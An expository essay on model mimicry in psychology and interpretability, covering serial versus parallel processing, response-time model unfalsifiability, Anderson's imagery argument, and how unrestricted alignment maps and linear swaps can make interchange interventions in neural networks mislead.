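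An experimenter can use this difference only by finding out which item finished first. If the data contain only total times, a parallel model in which both items have rate 1 matches the serial model that no parallel model could otherwise match. In the serial model, one stage has rate 2 and the other has rate 1. In the parallel model, the first completion comes at rate 2 and the second follows at rate 1. So the total times have the same distribution in both models, with an average of 1.5.

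Townsend says the same of response times in general. In some kinds of experiment, the parallel models form a subset of the serial ones, so the data may rule out every parallel model but can't support a parallel model while ruling out every serial one. The reverse is often true of accuracy data, because if an experimenter cuts processing short, a parallel process may leave several items partly processed, while a conventional serial process leaves at most one.

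### Serial by convention

Psychologists kept drawing conclusions despite the mimicry results. Empirical work on the question slowed after the early 1970s, possibly because of those results, but by 1990 Townsend saw researchers again automatically treating a rising line as proof of serial processing. Some researchers mentioned the problem and then chose the serial account because it was simpler. Others argued that a large body of data and a comprehensive theory made the problem less serious.

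Townsend doubted that the serial account was always simpler. With practice on some search tasks, extra items come to add almost no time. If search was already parallel, practice has only increased its capacity, whereas if it was serial, practice has replaced one kind of process with another, which seems more complicated. He also worried that people soon accept an uncontested convention as fact, and so would come to believe that processing is serial when it only behaves "as if" it were.

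In 1978, the psychologist John Anderson made a more general argument from mimicry, about whether people think in mental images. Townsend was more optimistic, because serial and parallel models were equivalent only in the experiments that researchers had been running. In his 1990 article, he collected several experiments that could tell the two kinds of model apart.

One of them uses displays in which every item is a target, so finding any one item is enough to answer. A parallel process with unlimited capacity gets faster as targets are added, because the fastest of several comparisons is usually faster than a single one. A serial process needs to examine only the first item, so its time stays the same. Many limited-capacity parallel models also predict a speed-up, but the fixed-capacity model that reproduced Sternberg's line does not, because its first completion takes $1/V$ on average for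 any number of items. A speed-up is therefore evidence against serial search, but a constant time is consistent with both serial search and the fixed-capacity parallel model.

Another design compares two ways of showing five items. In one condition, all five are visible together for 200 milliseconds. In the other, each is visible alone for 200 milliseconds. A serial process has only about 40 milliseconds per item when they appear together, so it should be less accurate in that condition. A parallel process can use the full 200 milliseconds on every item in both conditions. Two research groups used this design around 1970, and their results supported parallel processing. The design assumes that showing items one by one doesn't disturb a serial process, and Townsend warns that it may still fail to distinguish a few models.

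### Speeding up one process at a time

The most developed approach changes the speed of each process separately. Sternberg introduced a version of it in 1969, using average response times. If two stages run one after the other, and one experimental factor lengthens the first stage while another lengthens the second, the two delays should add up. When they didn't, his method could not identify the architecture. Townsend and Nozawa (1995), in *Spatio-temporal properties of elementary perception*, worked out how whole distributions of response times should differ between serial and parallel processes. Psychologists call the resulting method systems factorial technology.

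The experimenter needs two factors, each of which makes one process slow (L, for low speed) or fast (H, for high speed). In a task where people look for dots, the factors could be the brightness of the left dot and the brightness of the right one. There are four conditions, LL, LH, HL and HH, where the first letter refers to process 1 and the second to process 2. For each condition, the experimenter estimates the survivor function $S(t)$, the proportion of responses that have not yet occurred at time $t$. The survivor interaction contrast is then

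$$\text{SIC}(t)=\big[S_{LL}(t)-S_{LH}(t)\big]-\big[S_{HL}(t)-S_{HH}(t)\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of slowing process 2 when process 1 is slow, and the second is the same effect when process 1 is fast. The contrast shows, at each moment, whether the effect of one factor depends on the other.

Suppose that the processes run in parallel and independently, and that the person responds when the first one finishes. No response has occurred by time $t$ only if both processes are still running, so the survivor function for the response is the product of the survivor functions for the two processes. Write $S_{1L}$ for process 1 when slow, and so on. The four products factorise:

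$$\text{SIC}(t)=\big[S_{1L}(t)-S_{1H}(t)\big]\,\big[S_{2L}(t)-S_{2H}(t)\big]\;\ge 0.$$

At any moment, a slow process is at least as likely as a fast one to still be running, so neither bracket can be negative, and therefore neither can the contrast.

If the person has to wait for both processes, a response has occurred by time $t$ only if both have finished. Write $F=1-S$ for the probability that a process has finished. The survivor function for the response is now $1-F_1F_2$, and the same algebra gives

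$$\text{SIC}(t)=-\big[F_{1H}(t)-F_{1L}(t)\big]\,\big[F_{2H}(t)-F_{2L}(t)\big]\;\le 0.$$

The contrast is never positive. Neither derivation depends on a particular distribution, so the signs hold for any distribution of times, including the exponential. They also hold for any capacity, provided it is the same in all four conditions. That condition is reasonable because the number of items never changes, whereas Sternberg's original experiment varied it.

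When a serial process stops after one item, its response time is a mixture, equal to process 1's time with some probability and process 2's time otherwise. Slowing process 2 therefore has the same effect whether process 1 is slow or fast, and the contrast is zero at every moment. When a serial process has to complete both items, their average times add up, so the total area under the contrast is zero, but the contrast is negative for short times and positive for long ones.

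An artificial case in which times never vary shows where this shape comes from. Let each process take 100 milliseconds when fast and 200 when slow:

| Process | LL | LH and HL | HH | SIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both needed | 400 | 300 | 200 | −1 from 200 to 300 ms, then +1 until 400 ms |
| Serial, one is enough | 200 | 100 or 200, equally often | 100 | 0 throughout |
| Parallel, both needed | 200 | 200 | 100 | −1 from 100 to 200 ms |
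| Parallel, one is enough | 200 | 100 | 100 | +1 from 100 to 200 ms |

In the first row, everyone has responded in condition HH by 250 milliseconds and nobody has in the other three, so the contrast is $(1-1)-(1-0)=-1$. At 350 milliseconds only the LL responses remain, and the contrast is $(1-0)-(0-0)=1$. With real, variable times the steps become smooth curves.

The curve can also distinguish a coactive process, in which two sources of information flow into a single channel before the person decides, from a parallel process in which one item is enough. Averages can't separate the two because the area under the curve is positive in both cases. But the coactive curve dips below zero before turning positive.

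The manipulation distinguishes the two models in the earlier example, which had identical response times. Suppose the experimenter doubles the speed of item 1. In the parallel model, $v_1$ rises from 2 to 4, nothing else changes, and the average total time falls from 7/6 to 1.05. The serial model can match this only if it starts with item 1 on four trials in five instead of two in three, and if the rate of its first stage rises from 3 to 5 whichever item comes first. Making item 1 easier would therefore have to speed up the processing of item 2 on trials when item 2 comes first, before work on item 1 has begun.

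The serial and parallel models predict the same distribution of response times in the original condition, so collecting more data there would not have helped distinguish them. The new condition can separate the models because we restrict what each may change between conditions.

### When the manipulation affects both processes

That restriction is selective influence, the assumption that each factor changes only one process. All the signatures depend on this assumption, and a single violation of it can turn one signature into another.

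The serial process in the first row of the table can produce the same pattern as a parallel one if people concentrate harder when both items are difficult. If this cuts LL from 400 to 300 milliseconds, HH takes 200 and every other condition takes 300. The contrast is then −1 between 200 and 300 milliseconds and zero elsewhere, as it is for a parallel process that waits for both items. A parallel process can also produce the serial pattern. If two difficult items interfere with each other and raise LL in the third row from 200 to 300 milliseconds, the contrast becomes negative and then positive, with equal areas.

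Researchers usually check that responses are slowest in LL and fastest in HH at every point of the distribution. A violation would show that something is wrong. Both of these counterfeits pass the check because they keep the conditions in the expected order, with some ties. So selective influence needs support from outside the response times, such as a reason to think that the brightness of one dot can't affect the processing of the other.

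Cox and Criss (2019), in *Parametric supplements to systems factorial analysis*, think the assumption is unlikely to hold in many areas of psychology. They also list practical obstacles. Estimating a distribution takes hundreds of trials per person in every condition, and people have to make few errors. Someone who is still learning the task may also switch from one kind of process to another, so that their data mix the signatures of both.

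Their alternative is to fit specific models of how evidence accumulates and estimate the probability that each architecture describes a given person. In simulations, this worked with as few as three trials per person per condition when the analysis pooled information across people. However, the conclusions depend on the chosen models, and the method covers only parallel architectures. In *Extending systems factorial technology to errored responses*, Little, Yang, Eidels and colleagues (2022) used the original framework to address the problem of errors.

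Researchers who study neural networks can alter one component directly, but this does not guarantee selective influence, because other components can change in response. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, other heads took over the copying.

### Sternberg's task again

Psychologists have since applied the method to a version of Sternberg's task. Five people in Belgrade memorised two nonsense words and then judged whether a third word was one of them. The experimenters slowed a comparison by choosing a memorised word that sounded like the test word, such as MAL for NAL, and sped it up by choosing one that didn't, such as FAS. They analysed the trials where the correct answer was "no", because these require both comparisons. Each person contributed 300 to 400 trials per condition.

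When the test word came two seconds after the list, as in Sternberg's experiment, four of the five people showed the parallel signature and one showed the serial signature. When it came after 0.7 seconds, one person still showed the parallel signature and the other four showed the serial one. Some earlier researchers had suggested the opposite, that a short delay would encourage parallel search.

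Averaging the five people's results would have made the effects of the two factors appear to add up, and the experimenters would have concluded that everyone processed the words serially. Sternberg's line was an average over eight people. The Belgrade results don't show that his students searched in parallel, because the experiment used lists of only two words and few participants. The serial verdicts are also weaker than the parallel ones. They rest partly on not finding an interaction in the average times, and the tests had at most a 35% chance of detecting one of the size observed. The S-shaped curves are better evidence for serial processing, although one person's curve at the short delay fitted the serial prediction poorly.

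Shortcuts for distinguishing serial from parallel processing have been less successful. Williams, Eidels and Townsend (2014), in *The resurrection of Tweedledum and Tweedledee*, concluded that two humps in the response times can't tell the two apart either. The humps seem a natural sign of someone searching two items one by one and stopping at the target, with one hump for targets found first and one for targets found second.

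### Models with too much freedom

Systems factorial technology assumes that there are two processes to arrange. Trisha Van Zandt and Roger Ratcliff questioned this kind of assumption in *Statistical mimicking of reaction time data* (1995), showing that a single process can imitate models with several processes if its parameters vary from trial to trial.

A simple case shows how. Suppose that one exponential process runs at rate 3 on half the trials, when the person is alert, and at rate 1 on the other half. The probability that it is still running at time $t$ is

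$$\tfrac12e^{-3t}+\tfrac12e^{-t}.$$

The same formula describes a person who has two separate processes, one fast and one slow, and uses each on half the trials. Response times from this one condition can't distinguish the two explanations, however many we collect. Van Zandt and Ratcliff recommended testing specific models and collecting other measures alongside response times. In this example, measuring alertness on each trial might help.

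Unrestricted variability can do much more than this. *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time* (Jones and Dzhafarov, 2014) examines two popular families of models for quick decisions, in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold. In a linear ballistic accumulator, each possible answer has a counter that rises in a straight line, and the first counter to reach the threshold determines the answer. In a diffusion model, the evidence fluctuates randomly as it builds up. Both families let the average speed of the build-up vary between trials, and modellers usually assume that this speed is normally distributed.

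Jones and Dzhafarov proved that without such an assumption both families can fit any pattern of choices and response times perfectly. In a simplified accumulator with a threshold of 1, a counter that rises at rate $k$ reaches the threshold after $1/k$ seconds. If a person answered "left" after 0.5 seconds, a rate of 2 for the "left" counter and a lower rate for the "right" counter reproduce that trial. If the person answered "right" after 0.8 seconds on the next trial, a rate of 1.25 for the "right" counter and a lower rate for the "left" counter reproduce it. Choosing rates this way for every trial produces a distribution of rates that reproduces the data exactly, whatever they were. The usual model's predictions therefore come from its assumption that rates are normally distributed, which most users had regarded as a technical detail, and not from the idea of racing counters alone.

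Two groups replied in the same year. In *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown found the result useful but unsurprising. They wrote that any model with infinitely flexible distributions can fit anything, which is why nobody had proposed one in more than half a century. Philip Smith, Roger Ratcliff and Gail McKoon objected that the "diffusion" models that can fit anything contain little or no diffusion. In the standard model, most of the variation in response times comes from random wandering within a trial, whereas in the proof's models nearly all of it comes from differences between trials. Jones and Dzhafarov answered that it is still useful to know how much each assumption contributes to a model's success.

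The critics are right that data can contradict the models people actually use, such as one with normally distributed rates, because these models make definite predictions. But Jones and Dzhafarov's point matters for anyone who treats a good fit as evidence for the mechanism. If a different mechanism with a different distribution would fit equally well, the fit supports the combination of mechanism and distribution but provides little evidence for the mechanism alone.

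Jones and Dzhafarov also examined whether new manipulations would restrict the models, as manipulations had restricted serial and parallel ones. Modellers often assume, for example, that making a stimulus harder to see changes the rates but not the threshold. With free distributions, such assumptions excluded nothing, because the rates could have a different distribution in every condition. The one exception was the assumption that telling people to favour speed over accuracy does not change the rates. This does restrict the models, because the same distribution of rates must then account for two sets of data, but Jones and Dzhafarov doubted that the assumption was true.

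## When the translation between algorithm and network is left free

In Jones and Dzhafarov's proof, models could fit any data because nothing limited how their parameters varied from trial to trial. Rival explanations have a similar freedom when nothing limits how the internal states of one correspond to those of the other. John Anderson's 1978 argument about mental images relies on this freedom. Interpretability researchers have run into the same problem, even though they can look inside the neural networks they study.

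### Pictures or propositions

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about what the mind stores when a person pictures something, such as a chessboard. Some thought it stores something like a picture, an array of points laid out as they would be in space. Others thought it stores a set of propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, and that it stores what people read in the same form.

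Much of the evidence for mental pictures came from experiments on mental rotation. People saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. The greater the tilt, the longer they took, which would make sense if they gradually turned a mental picture upright. Two defenders of images, Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz, argued that turning a description by 180 degrees should instead be especially easy, because one only has to reverse every relation, so that right becomes left. Yet people take longer over 180 degrees than over 45.

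Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, pointed out that pictures don't have to be rotated gradually either. A computer can redraw a picture at 180 degrees as easily as at a small angle. The image theorists had assumed that the process takes small steps, and a propositional theorist can assume the same. In Anderson's propositional model, the description lists the letter's strokes and the angle of its axis, and the process changes that angle a little at a time. Both models therefore predict that response times rise with the tilt.

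He generalised this into an argument with three premises:

1. Behaviour depends on a representation together with the processes that use it. Call these processes $E$, which encodes a stimulus $S$ as an internal state, $T$, which turns one state into another, and $D$, which turns a state into a response.
2. An invertible function $f$ translates every internal state of one theory into a state of its rival, so the rival encodes the stimulus as $E^*(S) = f(E(S))$.
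3. The rival's supporters may choose its other processes freely.

They can therefore choose $T^* = f\,T\,f^{-1}$ and $D^* = D\,f^{-1}$. In words, each process translates the rival's state back into the original theory's terms, does what the original process would have done, and translates the result forward again if it is a state. The rival's response to any stimulus is then

$$D^*\big(T^*(E^*(S))\big) = D\,f^{-1}\,f\,T\,f^{-1}\,f\,E(S) = D\big(T(E(S))\big).$$

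Each translation cancels with its inverse, so the rival theory gives the same response as the original. The rival also goes through the same sequence of steps, so it predicts the same response times if each step takes as long as the corresponding step in the original.

Suppose one calculating machine stores the numbers 100 and 1,000, multiplies them and displays 100,000. Another stores their base-10 logarithms, 2 and 3, adds them to get 5, and displays $10^5$, which is also 100,000. Here $f$ is the logarithm. Under the formula for $T^*$, the second machine would turn its logarithms back into numbers, multiply them and take the logarithm of the product. But adding the logarithms gives the same result, because $\log ab = \log a + \log b$, so the rival theory need not repeat the original's steps. Anderson noted that his formula shows only that some imitating process exists, and that in actual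 examples there had always turned out to be a simpler process than the one the formula gives.

The imitation can fail if $f$ has no inverse. Suppose the second machine keeps only two decimal places. The logarithms of 200 and 201 are 2.301 and 2.303, so it stores 2.30 for both and gives the same product for either. The first machine gives different products, so we can tell the machines apart by their outputs alone.

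### What could break the tie

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) rejected the second premise. One of the five fallacies he listed in Anderson's article was the belief that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. He argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively. He also denied that propositional models deserve as much credence as image models merely because they can account for the same data.

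The rounding machine supports him on the second premise. Anyone who uses the argument must establish that premise for each pair of theories, and a memory that loses detail may violate it. Noise is a harder case. If one of the second machine's logarithms is too high by 0.01, the answer is too high by about 2.3%, however large the numbers are. If one of the first machine's numbers is wrong by a fixed amount, the percentage error is larger when that number is small. This difference seems measurable, but it disappears if a defender of the first machine supposes that its errors grow in proportion to the numbers it stores. We can rule that out only with an independent reason to limit the errors, just as psychologists needed a reason from outside the response times to believe in selective influence.

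Another critic, Zenon Pylyshyn, wanted evidence about the steps between input and output. According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, he thought the main evidence for choosing between programs with the same outputs is "relative complexity evidence", which compares how much work different problems require. For example, long multiplication takes more steps for longer numbers, while adding two logarithms of fixed length always takes the same number of steps. If a machine is slower at 4,721 × 3,856 than at 7 × 8, that favours the explanation that it uses long multiplication rather than logarithms.

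The third premise allows a way around this evidence, because the second machine's adder might run slowly whenever the numbers are long. Pylyshyn answered that basic operations like the adder's belong to a fixed architecture, which researchers have to establish separately and which can't change with what a person knows or wants. This rules out adjusting the adder's speed for each problem to save the theory.

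Anderson replied to both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). He had already conceded in his original article that the rival's operations might have to run faster to match response times, and that better knowledge of the brain could rule out such speeds. He also thought that simplicity and efficiency might show whether the mind uses one kind of code or several, but not what the codes are like.

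He was more hopeful about physiological evidence, at least in principle. Opening the brain and watching it operate on pictures or propositions would seem to settle the question. Anyone who saw a picture-like grid on the brain's surface and still doubted that the brain used pictures would be taking scepticism too far. But neuroscientists had nothing close to this, and the indirect evidence fitted both theories. For instance, the right half of the brain seems better at spatial tasks, but that could be because it holds pictures, propositions about visual things, or just the procedures for those tasks.

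Later physiological evidence has not ended the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people picturing a scene move their eyes partly as they would if they were looking at it. The image gets worse if they keep their eyes still or move them in an unrelated way. Supporters of a third theory, the enactive theory, think that imagining something means carrying out part of the activity of perceiving it, and they count these experiments in their favour. Defenders of mental pictures say their theory can accommodate the results. In 2005, Kosslyn and his colleagues reported brain scans that they took to refute the enactive theory. The encyclopedia's entry, which is sympathetic to the enactive theory, says that the theory predicted the same scans.

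### Opening the machine

Researchers who study neural networks have the access that neuroscientists lacked, but that access doesn't settle which explanation is right if they can still freely choose how to translate between algorithm and network.

Suppose we open the second calculating machine and find registers that contain 2 and 3. It may be adding logarithms, or it may be multiplying numbers stored in an unusual notation. We run an interchange intervention with 100 × 1,000 as the base and 10 × 1,000 as the source, which replaces the 2 in the first register with 1. The machine adds 1 and 3, and the display shows 10,000. The multiplication hypothesis predicts the same result, since 10 × 1,000 is 10,000. The two hypotheses agree on every such swap, because any value we insert is the logarithm of some number.

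We could instead add 1 to the first register. The machine then adds 3 and 3 and displays 1,000,000. If the register worked like those in the first machine, adding 1 would change 100 to 101, and the display would show 101,000. This test settles the question only if we agree beforehand that a register's reading is the number itself. Someone still free to choose the translation can describe our edit as multiplying the first number by ten, and so also predict 1,000,000.

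A free translation can change which variables a system appears to have, as well as rename their values. This counts against the reply that these are two descriptions of one machine and that nothing is left to decide. Anderson was sympathetic to that reply and endorsed the feeling that the distinction between two models becomes almost meaningless when their operations correspond exactly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe two circuits for a version of hierarchical equality in which each object is 0 or 1. The first circuit is the algorithm with two match variables. The second has a gate $d_1$ for whether the first pair matches and a gate $d_2$ that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. This circuit then copies $d_2$ to its output. None of its gates computes whether the second pair matches. But $d_1$ and $d_2$ agree exactly when the second pair matches, so we can define a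 variable that is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. Replacing $d_2$ with this variable is an invertible change that turns the second circuit into the first.

This translation also passes interchange interventions. Take 0001 as the base, where only the first pair matches, and 0100 as the source, where only the second pair does. The answer to both is "false". The algorithm with two match variables predicts that moving the source's second match into the base will make the answer "true", since both pairs then match. Copying $d_2$ directly from the source changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Instead, we set the translated variable for the second match to 1, which means that the two gates must agree. Gate $d_1$ is 1 in the base, so translating back sets $d_2$ to 1, and the circuit outputs "true" as predicted.

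In the circuit's terms, we made $d_2$ copy $d_1$. The translation performed part of the algorithm when it computed what to write. Every intervention of this kind has the right effect, so the correspondence between the two circuits is exact. But as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out, an exact correspondence does not establish where each of the algorithm's variables is represented. The locations given in a mechanistic explanation therefore depend on which translations a researcher allows.

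Geiger, Harding and Icard connect this to an older problem in philosophy. On an early account, a physical system implements a program if some mapping takes the system's successive states to the program's. Critics objected that with enough freedom in the mapping, almost anything would implement almost any program. David Chalmers responded with a stricter account, in which the system's parts must correspond to the program's parts and have matching causal relations. Causal abstraction makes this idea precise. It is still an open question which mappings to admit, and Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that lax rules may lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

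### Any algorithm, any network

Sutter and colleagues proved how far an unrestricted alignment map can go. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. This is true of text and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses any information about the input. The researchers prove that this is almost certain for a transformer, the usual design for language models, when its weights are random. The proof ignores the rounding that happens on real computers.
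3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer. Language models with large vocabularies can violate this in theory, but they seem to satisfy it in practice.
4. The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order of layers, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

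Under these assumptions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map that gives it an IIA of exactly 100% on the network.

The two XOR algorithms from earlier illustrate the idea of the proof. Under algorithm A, a site in the network carries $u$, which is 1 if at least one input is 1. Under algorithm B, it carries $p$, which is 1 only for the input 10. Suppose the network has a layer with two units, and we may re-express their activations in any invertible way.

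We can number the four inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4 and define a map that turns each input's activations into a pair of coordinates, both equal to the input's number. For example, 01 becomes (2, 2). Such a map exists because the four inputs have different activations. The first coordinate can then carry the algorithm's variable, whether that is $u$ or $p$, because the input's number determines both. The variable $u$ is 0 for number 1 and 1 for the rest, while $p$ is 1 for number 3 and 0 for the rest.

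A swap puts the source's number in the first coordinate and leaves the base's number in the second. With 00 as the base and 01 as the source, the result is (2, 1). No input produces this pair, so we are free to choose which activations it translates back into. Algorithm A predicts an output of 1 and algorithm B predicts 0, so each algorithm's supporter picks activations from which the network produces the predicted output. There are twelve mixed pairs like this. Once both supporters have chosen activations for all twelve, both algorithms score 16 out of 16 on the same layer, although they disagree about six of the sixteen swaps.

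The general proof works the same way, layer by layer. An invertible map can't send two mixed states to the same activations, so each mixed state needs its own. Unused activations are always available because the inputs and the mixed states that swaps can create are countable, while the activations that lead to a given answer are real-valued and uncountable.

This kind of alignment map is a lookup table of the algorithm's predictions. It requires only that the network keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer.

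The theorem covers only interventions whose values some input can produce, including values that arise from earlier swaps. It doesn't cover writing 2.5 into the first coordinate, for example, because the lookup table has no entry for that value. Formal definitions of causal abstraction can require more, but researchers normally test only the interventions that the theorem covers.

### What trained maps achieve

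A perfect map might exist without training finding it, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. They began with hierarchical equality, where each input was four objects and each object was a list of four numbers. They used a small network with three layers of 16 units, which got over 99% of ordinary inputs right.

They compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged and assigns individual units to each variable. The linear map rotates the activations, as in distributed alignment search, and may also reflect them. The non-linear map is a reversible neural network, which splits the activations into two parts and repeatedly adds some function of one part to the other. However complicated the functions are, subtracting them in reverse order undoes the map. They scored every map on examples held out from training.

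The identity maps generally did worst. With linear maps, the algorithm that stores both matches and the version that stores only the first match scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones. A researcher who used linear maps would conclude that the match variables are easiest to find early in the network. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100% in all three layers, so the scores no longer gave any evidence about where the variables are.

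The non-linear maps also worked on untrained networks. In a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for the algorithm with two match variables, where guessing would give about 50%. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores.

The algorithm that stores only the first object's identity had scored near chance in the earlier rotation experiments, and its IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps. If the network meets the five assumptions, the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the first object's identity but that the reversible network was too small to use it. The first object's identity is probably harder to fake than a match. A match has only two values, whereas here the map has to make the network respond correctly to a transplanted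 object that could be any list of four numbers. The earlier score still shows that no rotation of the kind tried could align the algorithm, but a low score is weaker evidence against an algorithm when a more powerful map might have succeeded.

Sutter and colleagues then studied indirect object identification in four models from Pythia, a family of open language models. The four had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which encoded whether the first or the second name is repeated. If the first name is repeated, as in the sentence about John and Mary, the answer is the second name, and otherwise the answer is the first.

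Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map in the middle layer, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on all four models when their weights were random. The two smaller models scored lower after training than before. The researchers suggest that long training confines a small model's activations to fewer directions, which makes the information in them harder to reach.

These results go beyond the theorem, because a random model doesn't perform the task and so fails the fifth assumption. It reliably names the right person only after the swap, so that ability must come from the alignment map. A random transformer's activations still contain information about the names and their order, and the map learned to read it and write in activations that lead to the predicted name. Because a score of 100% here reflects what the map can do, we can learn almost nothing from it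 about how the model works.

### Linear maps

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. A rotation can't encode an arbitrary lookup table. In a layer with two units, its only adjustable number is the angle, while the XOR construction needed twelve separate choices. On the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, scores with linear maps also followed the model's improvement more closely than scores with non-linear ones. The model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. The score with a linear map rose roughly as the model improved and came close to 100% only at the end of training, while a powerful non-linear map scored nearly 100% at every stage, including before training began.

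A linear map finds only variables that the network stores linearly. If the network stores a variable along a curve, a researcher who uses rotations may get a low score and reject the correct algorithm. But if the researcher allows any map, every algorithm passes. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, because there is no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. They say the Pythia results incline them towards the linear representation hypothesis, but they can't justify the inference formally.

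Even linear maps are flexible in large models. A rotation of $n$ coordinates has $n(n-1)/2$ adjustable numbers, which is 120 for the 16-unit layers in the equality network and 294,528 for the 768-unit layers in GPT-2 small. In the Pythia experiments, the IIA with a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotation was supplying some of the ability. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can pick up spurious features in trained models too.

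*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses a stricter rule. Its definition of a representation requires linear maps between a layer and the possible outputs, and these maps can't lengthen any vector. This should stop a map from amplifying a weak signal into a strong one, but it also requires assuming more about how networks store information.

### How much the map may do

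Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. If every layer preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe can compute anything that follows from the input, whether or not the network computes it. Interventions appealed to researchers partly as a way to show what information a network uses, not just what it contains, but they don't show this when the alignment map is unrestricted.

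Sutter and colleagues list several solutions that researchers proposed for probes, none of which settled the argument. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested checking how well a probe can memorise. They gave each word a random label, trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and compared its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real property. Others reported a probe's accuracy at each level of complexity, or measured how long a message must be to transmit the correct labels with the probe's help.

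The memorisation check carries over to alignment maps most directly, and at least one team has already used it for causal abstraction. The control is a network with random weights. If a map scores 80% on the random network, a score of 95% on the trained one is much less impressive than if the random one had scored 50%. A control like this would make the gains from non-linear maps in the 2025 community contest easier to interpret. The check is not exact, though, because a random network may be harder or easier to exploit than a trained one. The small Pythia models' scores, for example, fell after training.

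Penalising complexity relies on another result from Pythia. As the 410-million-parameter model trained, the simplest non-linear maps, with one or two layers, eventually reached 100% as well. So the complexity a map needs to reach a given score depends partly on the network. We could compare two rival explanations by finding the simplest map that gives each a score of, say, 95%. But the result may depend on how we measure complexity. A reversible network and a large rotation are complex in different ways, and a variable that is easy to map with one may be difficult with the other.

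### New inputs

A map that memorises the right output for each combination of inputs, like a lookup table, is useless for combinations it hasn't seen. With 1,000 sentences, there are 999,000 ways to combine a base with a different source, so such a map can't learn all the outputs from a few thousand examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which mappings to admit. Sutter and colleagues also think that generalisation should play a crucial role.

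How well this works depends on how new the inputs are. The scores above, including the 100% on random language models, came from examples held out of training, so an ordinary held-out test does not expose the problem. But a map trained on sentences with one set of names had low IIA on sentences with entirely different names. It had apparently learned something about the training names rather than a general way to find the variable. Testing on new names is therefore a much better check than testing on new sentences with old names.

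A failure on new names doesn't refute the algorithm, because a map trained on too few names might fail even when the algorithm is correct. A researcher could train maps for two rival algorithms on the same names and compare their scores on new ones. If only one map generalises, that is evidence for its algorithm.

But both might generalise. A single rule translates between the two equality circuits by setting the new variable to 1 when the gates agree. The rule works for every possible input, so it would pass any test of generalisation, and a penalty for complexity would hardly affect it. A linear map could not express it, so a researcher who allowed only linear maps would reject the claim that the second circuit stores whether the second pair matches. The researcher would be right if a network has to compute a variable itself to count as having it, but wrong if it is enough that a short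 rule can recover the variable from what the network does compute.

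## False features that pass intervention tests

Allowing only linear alignment maps rules out lookup tables, but a successful swap may still provide no evidence about how the network normally works. A swap along a single direction can connect two parts of a layer that are normally unconnected. The network then gives the predicted output, and the researcher reports a variable that the swap created.

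### Joining two unrelated directions

Suppose a language model reads a singular subject, "the man" or "the woman", and must choose between "is" and "are". One of its layers has two units. The first is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, but no later layer uses it. The second controls the verb: the model outputs "are" when this unit is above zero and "is" when it is below. Both subjects are singular, so the second unit is −0.5 for both, and the layer's state is (−1, −0.5) for the man and (1, −0.5) for the woman.

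An absurd hypothesis would be that feminine subjects take plural verbs. With the man as base and the woman as source, swapping the first unit gives (1, −0.5), and the verb is still "is". Swapping the second unit changes nothing, and swapping both units also gives "is".

A researcher who uses a linear map can also swap along the diagonal between the two units, which is the unit vector $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. This replaces the base's component along $v$ with the source's and leaves the perpendicular component alone:

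$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big[v\cdot(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\,v.$$

The two states differ by (2, 0), whose component along $v$ is $\sqrt2$. The swap therefore adds $\sqrt2\,v = (1, 1)$ to the base, giving (0, 0.5). The model then outputs "are", as the absurd hypothesis predicts. The first unit determined how far the state moved, and the resulting change in the second unit changed the verb.

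The diagonal is a 45-degree rotation of the axes, so distributed alignment search could learn it. The example is a numerical version of a thought experiment by Sutter and colleagues, who imagine adding an inert gender neuron to a model that handles English grammar correctly.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this problem an interpretability illusion. They call a direction disconnected if changing the state along it never affects the output, and dormant if such a change could affect the output but the state hardly varies in that direction across the task's inputs. A swap along a mixture of the two can activate the dormant direction.

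Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swaps give these results:

| Part swapped | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
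| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal swap leaves the third unit at 1 but has the same effect as swapping that unit. No input produces the state after the diagonal swap, (3, 2, 1), or the state after the third-unit swap, (1, 0, 5), so an unusual internal state is not enough to show that a swap is misleading.

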